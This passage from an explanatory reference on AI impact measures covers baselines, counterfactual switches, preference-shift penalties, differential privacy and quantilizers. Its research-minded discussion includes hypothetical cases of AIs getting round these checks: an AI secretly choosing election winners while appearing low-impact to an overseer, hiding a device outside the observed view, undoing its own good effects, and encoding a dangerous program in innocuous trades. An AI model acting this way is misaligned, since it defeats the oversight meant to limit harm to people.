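Using the starting state as the baseline requires no calculation, but it penalizes the agent for every change, whoever caused it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that the movement of a clock's hands would add to the penalty. An agent with this baseline therefore has a reason to interfere with changes other people make. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent only has to reach a goal square that the sushi doesn't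 block. Without a penalty, the agent usually left the dish alone. With a penalty on lost reachability or on changes in attainable goals, it took the sushi off the belt, because nobody can restore the dish once the customer has eaten it.

The inaction baseline removes this problem, since the customer also eats the sushi in the world where the agent never acts. But it gives the agent a reason to undo its own good results, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. They rewarded an agent for taking a vase off a belt before it fell off the end and broke. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent is penalized while its own vase is intact. Suppose the reward for the rescue is 50 and the penalty is 2 for every step on which the vase is intact but the baseline vase is broken. After 17 such steps, the agent's total is 16. If it puts the vase back on the belt and the vase breaks after 5 of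 those steps, its total is 40. The AI in the previous section that cures cancer and then kills people to hold the death rate steady has the same incentive. Naiff and Goel add that reversing an old change can be especially harmful, because people may have made decisions that rely on it.

With stepwise inaction, the agent compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so it is penalized for each change only once and gains nothing by reversing it. The table shows how agents with a discounted relative reachability penalty behaved under the three baselines.

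| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes it off the belt | Rescues it |
| Inaction | Leaves it alone | Rescues it, then puts it back |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves it alone | Rescues it |

Stepwise inaction has remained popular. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it for the same reasons.

In its simple form, however, this baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the new baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate the future from both states, with the agent doing nothing from then on, and compare averages over all later steps:

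average value from s = (1 − γ) × Σ over k ≥ 0 of γ^k × V_x(state k steps after s)

V_x is one of the values from the previous section, such as how easily the agent could reach a particular state, and γ gives later steps less weight.

This correction creates another difficulty. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) illustrates it with a robot on its way to the shops. When the robot opens the front door, the simulation shows the wind knocking over a vase, so the robot is penalized immediately. If it then closes the door and saves the vase, the penalty is not refunded. If the penalty counts gains as well as losses, closing the door even adds to it, because doing nothing would now leave the vase broken. People want the robot to offset its effects in this case, but stepwise inaction removes its incentive to do so.

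Doing nothing can also be dangerous, since a self-driving car that stops steering on a winding road will crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that if this crash is the baseline, the car receives no penalty for spilling a passenger's coffee, because the crash would spill it too. Lindner and colleagues add that plain inaction fails in the same way if the AI takes over from a human driver while the car is moving. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline here, but somebody has to work out the equivalent for every other task.

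*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* describes the assumption about the world behind each baseline, and none of these assumptions holds everywhere. The starting state suits a world that is already arranged well, and inaction suits one that processes already under way will arrange well. Stepwise inaction suits a world where people keep adjusting to what the agent does.

### An AI that happens to be off

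In Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, the gas blocks the AI's start signal (the event ¬X), so the AI is present but idle. This baseline differs slightly from all three, because even an idle AI can affect people who know it is there.

Armstrong and Levinstein also condition on ¬X rather than intervening to bring it about. Conditioning means considering the possible worlds in which the signal failed, together with whatever made it fail, while intervening means taking the expected world and blocking the signal, leaving everything else as it was. They chose conditioning for simplicity and accept that a causal comparison may be better for measuring what the AI brings about.

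Conditioning on the signal's failure can give a very different comparison world from intervening to make it fail. As an example made for this reference, suppose the designers are 99.9% sure that the gas blocks one signal in a billion, but there is a 0.1% chance that they built the device badly and it blocks half of them. Given that the signal failed, the probability that the device was built badly is about 99.9998%. Conditioning therefore compares the AI's world with one in which the designers almost certainly built the device badly, and their other machines may also fail. An intervention would leave the chance of a bad device at 0.1%. The two comparisons agree only if the failure is independent of everything else that matters.

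People in the baseline world would also notice the failure. Armstrong's separate post, *humans get different counterfactuals*, points out that they might behave erratically because they conclude that all their models are wrong, or they might turn the AI on again. The post proposes sending the signal through an extra stage that blocks it 1% of the time, in a way that people can't distinguish from the rare failure. If the rare failure has a one in a million chance, people who find the AI off will be about 99.99% sure that the extra stage blocked the signal. A 1% risk is also high enough for them to plan ahead and commit to not restarting the AI at once. The AI still uses the rare failure as its baseline, but people in that world behave as they would if the extra stage had blocked the signal.

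Experiments with real people face a similar problem. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that participants who know they don't have access to AI may become discouraged and put in less effort, which exaggerates the benefit of AI. Others may work harder to compete, which makes the benefit look smaller.

### The voter's breakfast

Even if everyone agrees on the baseline, small differences between the two worlds can grow into large ones. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day. Alice wins the election instead of Bob, partly because the voter gets apricots instead of biscuits. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that this should not count as high impact, since all sorts of small things could have swung such a close election. They therefore propose counting only predictable changes.

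The measured impact then depends on how well the AI predicts. Suppose the observer sees only who wins. An AI that knows nothing about the voter gives Alice a 50% chance with or without its breakfast, so the total variation distance is 0. An AI with a perfect model predicts that Alice will win if it serves apricots and that Bob would have won without the breakfast, so the distance is 1. Serving biscuits instead would avoid this difference, but for such an AI every action has close to the maximum impact, just as lifting a finger does for an ideal observer.

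Armstrong and Levinstein saw limited foresight as an advantage, because it blurs small accidental effects while large deliberate ones remain visible. But Lindner and colleagues point out that the better an AI predicts, the stronger its incentive to do nothing, even though it needs good predictions to avoid side effects. If the designers lower the penalty until the AI acts, the penalty may no longer distinguish a hurricane from a harmless change in the weather. Describing the world more coarsely doesn't solve this, because small disturbances eventually affect coarse variables too.

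Letting a weaker observer, such as a human overseer, decide what is predictable can hide a large impact. Suppose an AI can foresee how people's breakfasts will affect a hundred close elections, and uses them to elect whichever candidate favours its project. These candidates come equally from both parties. The overseer doesn't know which breakfasts matter and would have given every candidate a 50% chance anyway. The AI chose all hundred winners, but it has had no impact when judged by the overseer's predictions.

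*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a simulated environment for testing side effects, compares distributions of outcomes instead of single outcomes. It runs the world many times without the agent's actions and many times continuing from the agent's trajectory, then checks whether the same things happen about equally often in both sets of runs. By this standard, moving a storm from Tuesday to Wednesday is harmless if storms remain as common as before. This is sensible in a simulator that draws fresh random numbers for each run, but in the real world a capable AI may already know some of what the simulator treats as random, and it can use that knowledge to choose where a storm goes.

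Counting only predictable effects works for accidents nobody could foresee, but gives little guidance for an AI that foresees far more than people do. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the measure of difference has to distinguish bad effects from neutral ones, which requires some account of what people value.

### What a person would have come to want

People change their minds without any AI, so the starting state, meaning the preferences they have now, is a poor baseline for judging manipulation. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses a different baseline for systems that choose the items in a user's feed. The ideal comparison would be with the preferences of someone who could see and process all the available content and choose freely from it. No such person exists, so the paper uses a recommender that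 picks items at random, and calls the resulting changes natural preference shifts.

In their model, preferences u and items x are both vectors, and a user's engagement with an item is x·u, which is high when the two point in similar directions. The distance from the natural course is

D = Σ over t of E[ x_t·u_t − x_t·u_t(natural) ]

where x_t is the item the user chose at step t. D is large if the user enjoys the items now but would not have enjoyed them had their preferences developed naturally.

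Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose preferences were angles on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users became more predictable near two other angles, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. A myopic recommender aimed for immediate engagement, and a long-term one learned to maximise engagement over the whole interaction. A third planned ahead too, but its training also rewarded items that users would have liked under their initial and natural preferences. The table shows total engagement with the chosen items, judged by each set of preferences.

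| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender drove users towards one spot on the circle. Its users were the most engaged, but D was 8.58, compared with 3.70 for the myopic recommender and 0.71 for the penalised one. The method also worked without direct access to preferences. When a model trained on past choices replaced the users during training, the recommender's three scores added up to 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it.

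These results show that a recommender can stay close to a chosen baseline with a moderate loss of engagement, but not that the baseline is good for users. The penalised recommender was trained on the sum of the three scores in the table, so its high total is to be expected. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and they acknowledge that real preferences are more complicated.

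A random feed is not neutral either, because it depends on the catalogue. If most of the available videos are angry, a random recommender shows mostly angry videos, and the "natural" user adapts to them. Real users have also spent years using earlier recommenders. Carroll and colleagues suggest estimating what each user preferred at the beginning and simulating forward from there, but this relies even more on the model.

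A later paper states the general definition. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a person by a sequence of cognitive states θ_0, θ_1 and so on, which determine how the person evaluates what the AI does. An AI with policy π influences the person if

P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | the AI does nothing)

where H is the number of steps. This is an indistinguishability definition with zero tolerance, in which the view is the history of the person's cognitive states. When Carroll and colleagues required an AI to have no influence in this sense, doing nothing was the only optimal policy in most of their examples. The requirement would also rule out teaching and therapy.

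Under a weaker rule, the AI may influence people, but the results are judged by the preferences they would have had without its influence. This can still go wrong, as in an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life if he tried it. Without the AI, he never tries it, so he goes on wanting to be a poet. An AI that serves this preference pushes him into a life that makes him miserable.

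Their example of Bob shows why choosing the natural course as the standard is a value judgement. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the AI shows him some, he will come to believe them and want more. It seems obvious that the AI should respect his original preferences. But suppose instead that Bob dislikes exercise, and that after a few sessions he would not want to live without it. The mathematics can be the same, yet many people would side with the later Bob. We can't tell from the probabilities which Bob is right. Anyone who uses the natural course as the standard accepts whatever shapes people without the AI, including advertising and habit.

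Carroll and colleagues also propose allowing influence only if the person, in every cognitive state they could reach, would rate the AI's policy at least as highly as inaction. This rule permits some beneficial influence without requiring anyone to decide which version of the person is right. It still uses inaction as the standard, and if the versions disagree strongly, inaction may be the only policy that meets it.

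### When everyone already uses AI

All of these baselines become harder to estimate once AI is in general use. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when measuring how much AI speeds up programmers. In early 2025, it found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. That August, it began a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, again randomising whether the developer could use AI on each task. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but both estimates were compatible with no effect.

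METR considers the new figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably contributed. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Withholding such tasks can change an estimate considerably. If AI saves 10% of the time on seven tasks and 90% on three others of the same length, the average saving is 34%, but a developer who withholds those three will appear to save only 10%.

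The experiment also measures how much participants have come to depend on AI, which is not the same as the difference between a world with AI and one without it. One participant compared working by hand to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Someone who had never used AI might do the same task by hand faster than this participant. Taking AI away from someone used to it resembles stepwise inaction, the baseline under which the car crashes.

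People who don't use AI may still be affected by it. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) compares the output of researchers who write with AI to that of others, some of whom have co-authors who use it. It estimates that AI raised productivity by 81% in 2025 when the comparison group excludes authors who had links to future AI users before the study period. The estimate rises to 88% when the group excludes authors with such links at any time. One would expect this increase if AI had also helped the comparison group, but the analysis doesn't limit how large that effect could be.

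For a whole population, researchers often have to compare the present with the past. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024) analysed over a million hours of speech and found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common after its release in November 2022. This comparison uses a starting-state baseline, so it also counts changes that would have happened anyway. An abrupt rise is less likely to have happened anyway, but *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), which found a moderate rise in such words in unscripted speech, notes that language models may have amplified trends already under way. People who have never used a chatbot cannot show how speech would have changed without chatbots, because they hear the same words from people who have.

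## What would differential privacy guarantee about an AI's influence?

A rare catastrophe adds little to total variation distance, and a limit on each action doesn't show how much a long series of actions can change. Differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about people without exposing any one of them, addresses both problems. It limits the ratio between two probabilities instead of their difference, and its composition theorems limit how much the guarantee can weaken with repeated use.

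### Neighbouring datasets and noise

Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives the example of an employer that pays for its employees' healthcare and therefore sees how many of them are being treated for cancer. The count includes no names, but if it rises from 12 to 13 on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess that person's diagnosis.

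Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one person's record. In some versions of the definition this means changing a record, and in others it means adding or removing one. Let M be a randomised procedure that turns a dataset into an output. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr( M(D) ∈ S ) ≤ e^ε × Pr( M(D′) ∈ S ) + δ

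With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing one record can make any output at most 1.105 times as probable. The inequality also limits how far a probability can fall, because it still holds when D and D′ are swapped. δ is an allowance for failures, and Steinke suggests keeping it to one in a million or less, while ε can be around 1.

Procedures usually meet the definition by adding noise. Laplace noise is a random number, positive or negative, whose probability density falls by a constant factor with each unit of distance from zero. If one person can change a count by at most 1, Laplace noise with a scale of 1/ε satisfies the definition. For ε = 0.1 the scale is 10, so the published count is wrong by 10 on average. The chance that the published count exceeds 20 is 22.5% if the true count is 12 and 24.8% if it is 13, a ratio of 1.105. The employer learns almost nothing about the new employee, but an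 error of 10 makes a count of 12 nearly useless. The same noise would hardly matter in a count of 12,000 patients.

Differential privacy limits how well an observer can use the output to tell two neighbouring datasets apart. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time can detect the change at most 5.5% of the time. If the two datasets are equally likely beforehand, even an observer with unlimited computing power who knows every other record guesses correctly at most 52.5% of the time. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2015) uses this interpretation to improve the theorem on how the guarantee weakens with repeated use.

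The guarantee also holds after post-processing. Anything calculated from the output without using the data again is at least as private as the output.

### Why the limit is a ratio

Suppose a hospital publishes one patient's full record, picked at random from 1,000. Changing one record affects the output only if the hospital picks that record, so the total variation distance between the output distributions for two datasets that differ in one record is at most 0.001, even though the hospital always exposes a patient. A tolerance of 0.0001 would forbid this, but it would also forbid useful statistics, because replacing all 1,000 records one at a time could then shift the output distribution by at most 0.1 in total, and the output would reveal very little about the patients.

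Steinke points out that total variation distance and KL divergence are not sensitive enough to improbable bad events, so a tolerance small enough to exclude bad procedures also excludes good ones. Limiting the ratio between the output's probabilities avoids this problem. If δ = 0, the hospital's procedure fails for every ε, because a changed record can appear in the output only if it is in the dataset. But a limit of 1.105 for each record allows 1,000 records together to determine the output almost completely.

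Pure differential privacy, where δ = 0, has the opposite fault of being too sensitive to events that practically never happen. The δ term exists to correct this. However, Bailie and Gong (2023), in *Differential Privacy*, point out that under the pure version, any output that is possible with one dataset is possible with its neighbours, so an attacker can never be certain which dataset produced it. Versions with a positive δ give up this assurance, and the hospital's procedure would even pass with δ = 0.001.

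### Repeated use and groups

If the employer receives a count with fresh noise every day, it can average the counts. After a year the average typically misses the true count by less than 1, and the new employee's diagnosis is exposed again. Composition theorems describe how fast the protection weakens. In basic composition the tolerances add up, so k outputs, each with tolerance ε, have a total tolerance of kε. Steinke shows that this is the best possible result when δ = 0.

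Advanced composition gives a smaller total in exchange for a positive δ:

total ε = ½kε² + ε × √( 2k × ln(1/δ) )

As long as the first term is small, the total grows roughly with the square root of k, because the outputs don't all favor the same dataset. With ε = 0.1, the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probabilities under the two datasets can be as high as 0.1, but its average is at most 0.005. Over 100 outputs, the sum of these logarithms averages at most 0.5, with a standard deviation of at most 1. It reaches 10, the limit in basic composition, only if every output favors the same dataset as strongly as possible. Both theorems also hold when each step depends on the results of earlier ones, which is how an AI agent works.

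The guarantee weakens for groups in a similar way. If c people's records change together, the ratio can reach e^(cε). With ε = 0.1, this is about 2.7 for ten people and 22,000 for a hundred. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, accept this because statistics are supposed to reveal facts about large groups.

### A limit on causal effect

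Researchers have disagreed about whether differential privacy works only if people's records are statistically independent. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) traces the disagreement to a confusion between correlation and causation. In the paper's example, Ada and her son Byron consider joining a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes affect both their records, so the survey's result may reveal more about her than ε suggests. But if someone changes only Ada's entry in the data, Byron's stays the same, so the probability of any result changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

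In causal notation, do(D_i = d) means that someone sets record i to d by intervention. Tschantz and colleagues prove that pure differential privacy is equivalent to requiring, for every population, every record i, all values d and d′, and every output o,

Pr( o | do(D_i = d) ) ≤ e^ε × Pr( o | do(D_i = d′) )

Medical researchers call the ratio between these two probabilities relative risk. So differential privacy limits a record's effect, and the limit applies to the record, not to the fact behind it. Changing Ada's genes would alter both records and could change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^(2ε).

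### The AI's switch as a record

A limit on causal effect can also serve as a definition of low impact. The derivation that follows is this reference's own. Treat the AI's switch as the record, "on" and "off" as its two values, and the observer's view of the world, V, as the output. The AI has low impact if, for every set S of possible views,

Pr( V ∈ S | do(on) ) ≤ e^ε × Pr( V ∈ S | do(off) ) + δ

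and the same holds with "on" and "off" exchanged. The view again has to leave out the switch. The closest published relative is Armstrong and Levinstein's likelihood-ratio penalty, which averages the ratio instead of limiting it for every event.

The table compares the highest probability an event can reach under this definition, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, and under a limit of 0.01 on total variation distance.

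| Probability without the AI | Limit on the ratio | Limit on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 1.11 in a million | 1.0001% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 2% |
| 50% | 54.8% | 51% |

For a catastrophe with a one in a million chance, the limit on the difference allows the probability to increase ten-thousandfold, while the limit on the ratio allows it to increase by about a tenth. For an event with an even chance, the ratio limit is more lenient, and an AI that raised a candidate's chance of winning a close election from 50% to 54% would satisfy it. Someone worried about both kinds of influence would need both limits.

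The limit on the ratio, like total variation distance, applies equally to good and bad events. With δ = 0, the AI may not cause anything that was impossible without it, even something harmless. With δ = 10^−6, it could cause an otherwise impossible catastrophe with a probability of one in a million.

Suppose the AI acts 100 times, and each action meets the definition with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, whatever happened before it. By basic composition, the whole series can multiply an outcome's probability by up to e^10, or about 22,000. A one-in-a-million chance could then become 2.2%. Advanced composition with δ = 10^−6 lowers the factor to about 316, so the same chance could become about 0.03%. An older version of the theorem gives a factor of about 550. For 30 actions or fewer, basic composition gives a lower limit than either version.

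An AI that runs for years takes far more than 100 actions. To keep a total ε of 0.1 over a million actions, each could have an ε of only 0.0000001 under basic composition, or about 0.00002 under advanced composition with the same δ. Even under the looser limit, an action that raised the probability of an outcome from 50% to 50.001% would use up its whole share. The designers could give important actions a larger share and the rest a smaller one. Steinke describes the same kind of budgeting in privacy and notes that it requires a value judgement about which parts of a system matter most.

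Post-processing should help with effects that spread, such as disturbed air that eventually changes the weather. If the view contained everything through which the AI could affect the future, the limit on the view would also apply to all later effects. Total variation distance has this property too. But a view that complete would probably reveal any action the AI took. With a narrower view, the AI could, for example, hide a device outside it, and the definition would not limit what the device did later.

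Applying the definition to several AIs closes the loophole that Arbital describes, in which two AIs are each ready to replace the other, so neither seems to make any difference. If each AI's switch is a record, differential privacy requires that flipping either switch have only a small effect, whether the other is on or off. This limits the effect of turning on one AI when the other is off and can't replace it. Together the two AIs can change a probability by a factor of at most e^(2ε), with the exponent doubling as it did for Ada's genes. The definition would also forbid Armstrong and Levinstein's arrangement for aiming a laser at an asteroid, because once one AI is on, the other's switch determines whether the laser hits.

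### The conflict with usefulness

Useful work often means making an unlikely success likely. If a disease has a 1% chance of being cured this year without the AI, an ε of 0.1 lets the AI raise the chance only to 1.1%. Raising it to 90% requires an ε of at least 4.5, which would also let a one-in-a-million catastrophe become 90 times as likely. Raising a discovery's chance from one in a million to 90% requires an ε of about 13.7, which would also let an equally rare catastrophe become 90% likely. The designers could exempt the success from the limit, but then they face the same difficulties with exemptions as Armstrong and Levinstein.

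Privacy has a similar conflict. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they could not learn without it. Dwork and Naor proved that no useful database can meet this standard. Suppose a person's exact height is private, and a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone who has heard that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can use the database to work out Gross's height, even if Gross is not in it.

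Their proof generalizes the story. Let w be the useful facts that people can learn from the database, and y a secret about someone in it. A person who knows both derives a random-looking key r from w and publishes y ⊕ r, which is y with its bits flipped wherever r has a 1. This string is practically useless by itself, but anyone who gets w from the database can recompute the key and recover the secret. A more elaborate version works even if the database adds noise to its answers, and neither version needs much computing power. Dwork and Naor concede that such an attacker is arguably contrived, but conclude that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". Encryption avoids the problem because the intended reader has a key that the eavesdropper lacks, whereas the intended reader of a database can also be the attacker.

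The argument also works against an absolute promise about AI, although Dwork and Naor do not apply it this way. Suppose the designers promise that an AI's answers will never enable a harm that would be impossible without them. Somebody could encrypt the plans for a weapon with a key derived from the answer to a difficult but innocent question. If the AI answered the question, it would make the plans readable. No AI that provides new information can keep the promise in every possible situation.

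Differential privacy replaces Dalenius's absolute guarantee with a relative one. Disclosures can still happen, but one person's decision to take part hardly makes them more or less likely. Statistics can be useful under this guarantee because an average over thousands of people depends very little on any one of them. The AI's switch, however, is like a dataset with only one record, so if the world hardly depends on whether the switch is on, the AI hardly does anything.

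### Who adds the noise?

In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) explain that the probabilities in the definition come from random choices controlled by the curator, who holds the data. Bailie and Gong add that these choices must stay secret, although everything else in the procedure can be public. When an AI acts in the world, there is usually no curator to add noise between the action and its effects. The available noise is the unpredictability of weather, markets and people, and the AI may be able to predict some of it.

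Suppose a town's daily electricity use varies around its average by Laplace noise with a scale of 10 units, and an AI can raise or lower the use by up to 1 unit. If the AI doesn't know the day's variation in advance, it can't make any set of readings more than 1.105 times as likely, so it meets the definition with ε = 0.1. An AI that can predict the variation can choose the digits after the decimal point. Without the AI, a reading ends in .000 about once in a thousand days. The AI could make this happen every day, and it would control anything important that depended on those digits.

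The designers could add their own noise by passing each decision the AI makes through a device that sometimes changes it. For a choice between two actions, the device would have to reverse the AI's decision 47.5% of the time to achieve an ε of 0.1. This might be acceptable for the colour of a button on a website, but not for a surgical robot. Noise in an action can injure someone, rather than only reducing accuracy as it does in a published table.

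Noise can also make the definition easier to satisfy by making the world worse. If the device causes random accidents on 1% of days whether the AI is on or off, the AI could raise the rate to 1.1% and still satisfy the definition. The baseline therefore has to be a world without the device, so that the accidents the device causes count as part of the impact.

Privacy researchers generally trust the procedure that adds the noise and worry about whoever reads its output, but here the procedure under suspicion is the AI itself. A proof of a few lines shows that adding Laplace noise to a count is private, but there is no comparable proof about how a large neural network will affect the world. Testing is a poor substitute for proof when the events are rare. To tell a probability of one in a million from 1.105 in a million, with a 5% chance of error either way, a tester would need about a billion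 independent runs. Probability ratios are easier to calculate for the AI's own choices than for their effects, which is one reason to compare the AI with a trusted policy instead.

### Privacy for each user

Differential privacy in its usual form can also be applied to an AI, with the users' data as the records and everything the AI shows its users as the output. If the AI meets this definition, changing one person's data hardly affects what it shows anyone, including that person. This limits how far the AI can tailor its messages to an individual's weaknesses.

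Suppose an online shop can send each customer either a frightening message or a neutral one, and the frightening one works only on anxious people. With ε = 0.1 and an even split between the two messages overall, an anxious customer can have at most a 52.5% chance of receiving the frightening message, and a calm customer at least a 47.5% chance. Over 100 messages, an anxious customer would receive about 52 or 53 frightening ones and a calm customer 47 or 48. Basic composition again allows a ratio of about 22,000 for this series, because someone who saw all the messages could often tell which customer was anxious, but the two customers would still receive nearly the same treatment.

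But the shop can also send the frightening message to everyone. The message then doesn't depend on anyone's data, so ε = 0, and every anxious customer receives it. Similarly, a chatbot that moves each of a million undecided voters from 50% to 51% can satisfy the definition perfectly if it uses the same arguments on all of them.

The AI can also learn from its users how to influence people in general. Dwork and Roth discuss a medical study that finds that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurance premiums may rise as a result, or the smoker may join a programme to quit. Differential privacy doesn't count either outcome as a breach, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without the smoker's data. If an AI finds that flattery sells subscriptions, differential privacy also allows it to flatter everyone.

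For this use, nobody has to trust the AI to add the noise. When people don't trust the organisation collecting their data, they can each randomise their own answer before sending it. Bailie and Gong describe this method as typical of data collection by technology companies. For a yes-or-no question, each person's device reverses the answer with probability 1/(e^ε + 1), which is about 27% for ε = 1 and 47.5% for ε = 0.1. Because post-processing preserves differential privacy, the guarantee holds whatever the AI does with the randomised answers.

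The guarantee can't cover all of a user's data in a conversation, because what the user types is also data. If it covered the user's messages, a request for a cake recipe would have to get nearly the same range of replies as a request for tax advice. A practical system has to exempt the current request, but that request alone may show that the user is anxious, lonely or in a hurry.

Limiting each person's influence also gives people little reason to lie, as McSherry and Talwar showed in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*. Suppose a city chooses a bus route from residents' reports of how much each route would help them. If the choice is differentially private with ε = 0.1, a resident who exaggerates can raise a favourite route's chance from 30% to at most 33.2%. On a scale where the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0, no lie can gain anyone more than 0.05 on average. *Differential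 Privacy in Game Theory and Mechanism Design* (2014) calls a procedure approximately truthful if the possible gain from lying is this limited. The same limit applies to the benefit of telling the truth, so people with another reason to lie, such as embarrassment, may still do so.

McSherry and Talwar's calculation for people who try to influence a procedure also applies to an AI that tries to influence people. Suppose the AI's reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, depends only on a differentially private summary of its users' ratings, again with ε = 0.1. Manipulating one user into giving a better rating can then raise the expected reward by at most 0.05, so the AI has little reason to single out a vulnerable person. For a hundred users, the guarantee allows the expected reward to grow by a factor of up to 22,000, which is no limit in practice, and the AI could still gain as much by manipulating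 all of them as it could without differential privacy.

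## Is an AI safe if it behaves almost like a trusted policy?

Comparing two policies is easier than comparing two versions of the world, at least one of which has to be estimated. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model, for example, calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) it might write next. Designers can compare these probabilities with those of a trusted policy, such as the way careful people do the same task. A trusted policy is also sometimes a better baseline than inaction. On a winding road, for example, it is safer to steer as a trusted driver would than to do nothing.

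If an AI is at most, say, ten times as likely as the trusted policy to take any given action, then any result of its action is also at most ten times as likely, and nobody has to predict what the results will be. This assumes that the world responds to an action the same way whoever takes it. But if a million copies of an AI each traded shares exactly as one careful person would, they could crash a market that one person could not.

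### Choosing from the best tenth

The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed an agent called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, describes it as a compromise between a human and an agent that maximises expected utility. Let D(a) be the probability that the trusted policy takes action a, and let U(a) be the action's expected utility according to the designers' formula. A q-quantilizer sorts the actions by U, keeps the best ones that together make up a share q of the probability under D, and picks one of them at random in proportion to D:

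Q(a) = D(a) / q if a is in the best share q, and 0 otherwise

With q = 0.1, a quantilizer picks from the best tenth of what the trusted person might do, and with q = 1 it imitates that person. An action on the boundary gets only the remaining probability, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action.

The designers' formula may omit something important. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, which can be anything as long as it is never negative. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is then

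Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ ( D(a) / q ) × c(a) = (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

A q-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost under the trusted policy. If a trusted person causes $2 of accidental damage per decision on average, a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most $20. If the person has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in 100,000. The bound holds even if the designers don't know what the hidden costs are.

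Taylor also proved that no agent with the same guarantee can achieve higher expected utility than a quantilizer. An agent that chose some action with probability greater than D(a)/q would break the guarantee if the entire hidden cost fell on that action. An agent that keeps the guarantee therefore does best by giving the most useful actions as much probability as the limit allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

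The quantilizer's limit is one of the two inequalities in pure differential privacy, with e^ε = 1/q. It restricts how much more probable an action can become, but not how much less probable. The quantilizer can therefore drop the trusted person's mistakes, but it may also drop some precautions. If the person checks the brakes 99% of the time, a 0.1-quantilizer may skip the check up to 10% of the time. If the person checks only 90% of the time, it may skip the check every time.

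### Several decisions

If a 0.1-quantilizer makes several independent decisions and their hidden harms add up, the total is still at most ten times the trusted person's. But if the harm depends on the combination of decisions, the factors of ten multiply, so the limit is 100 times for two decisions and a million times for six. For example, a fund manager who borrows heavily in one decision out of ten has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so six times in a row, which would bankrupt the fund. If heavy borrowing has the highest expected return, a 0.1-quantilizer based on this manager borrows heavily every time, and the fund goes bankrupt.

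Taylor gives another example, in which an AI buys or sells one share every minute. The trusted policy does either with equal probability. Another computer records the trades in a file as ones and zeros and, after a million trades, runs the file as a program. The AI could choose its trades to spell out a dangerous program, even though each trade would be only twice as probable as under the trusted policy.

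One remedy is to choose from the best tenth of all possible series of decisions, which keeps the total factor at ten but gives up most of the benefit. Suppose there are 100 decisions, and the trusted person's score on each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Quantilizing each decision separately gives an average score of 0.95, while quantilizing the whole series gives about 0.55. That is only slightly above the person's average of 0.50, because even the series in the best tenth consist mostly of ordinary decisions.

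*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to worlds with a finite number of states and gives an efficient algorithm for calculating the best policy. It assumes that the hidden harm is a sum of penalties for individual steps, so harm from a combination of actions counts only if the state records the earlier actions.

### Imitation is hard to beat

The guarantee limits hidden harm only relative to the trusted policy's own hidden harm, which may not be small. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly if ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility. If small actions can change the course of history, ordinary actions may have enormous hidden harms and benefits that cancel out. If each averages 100 under the trusted policy, the harm could rise to 1,000 under a 0.1-quantilizer, and nothing in the guarantee prevents the benefit from falling to zero. *How Useful Is Quantilization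 for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that if the hidden part of an action's value has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

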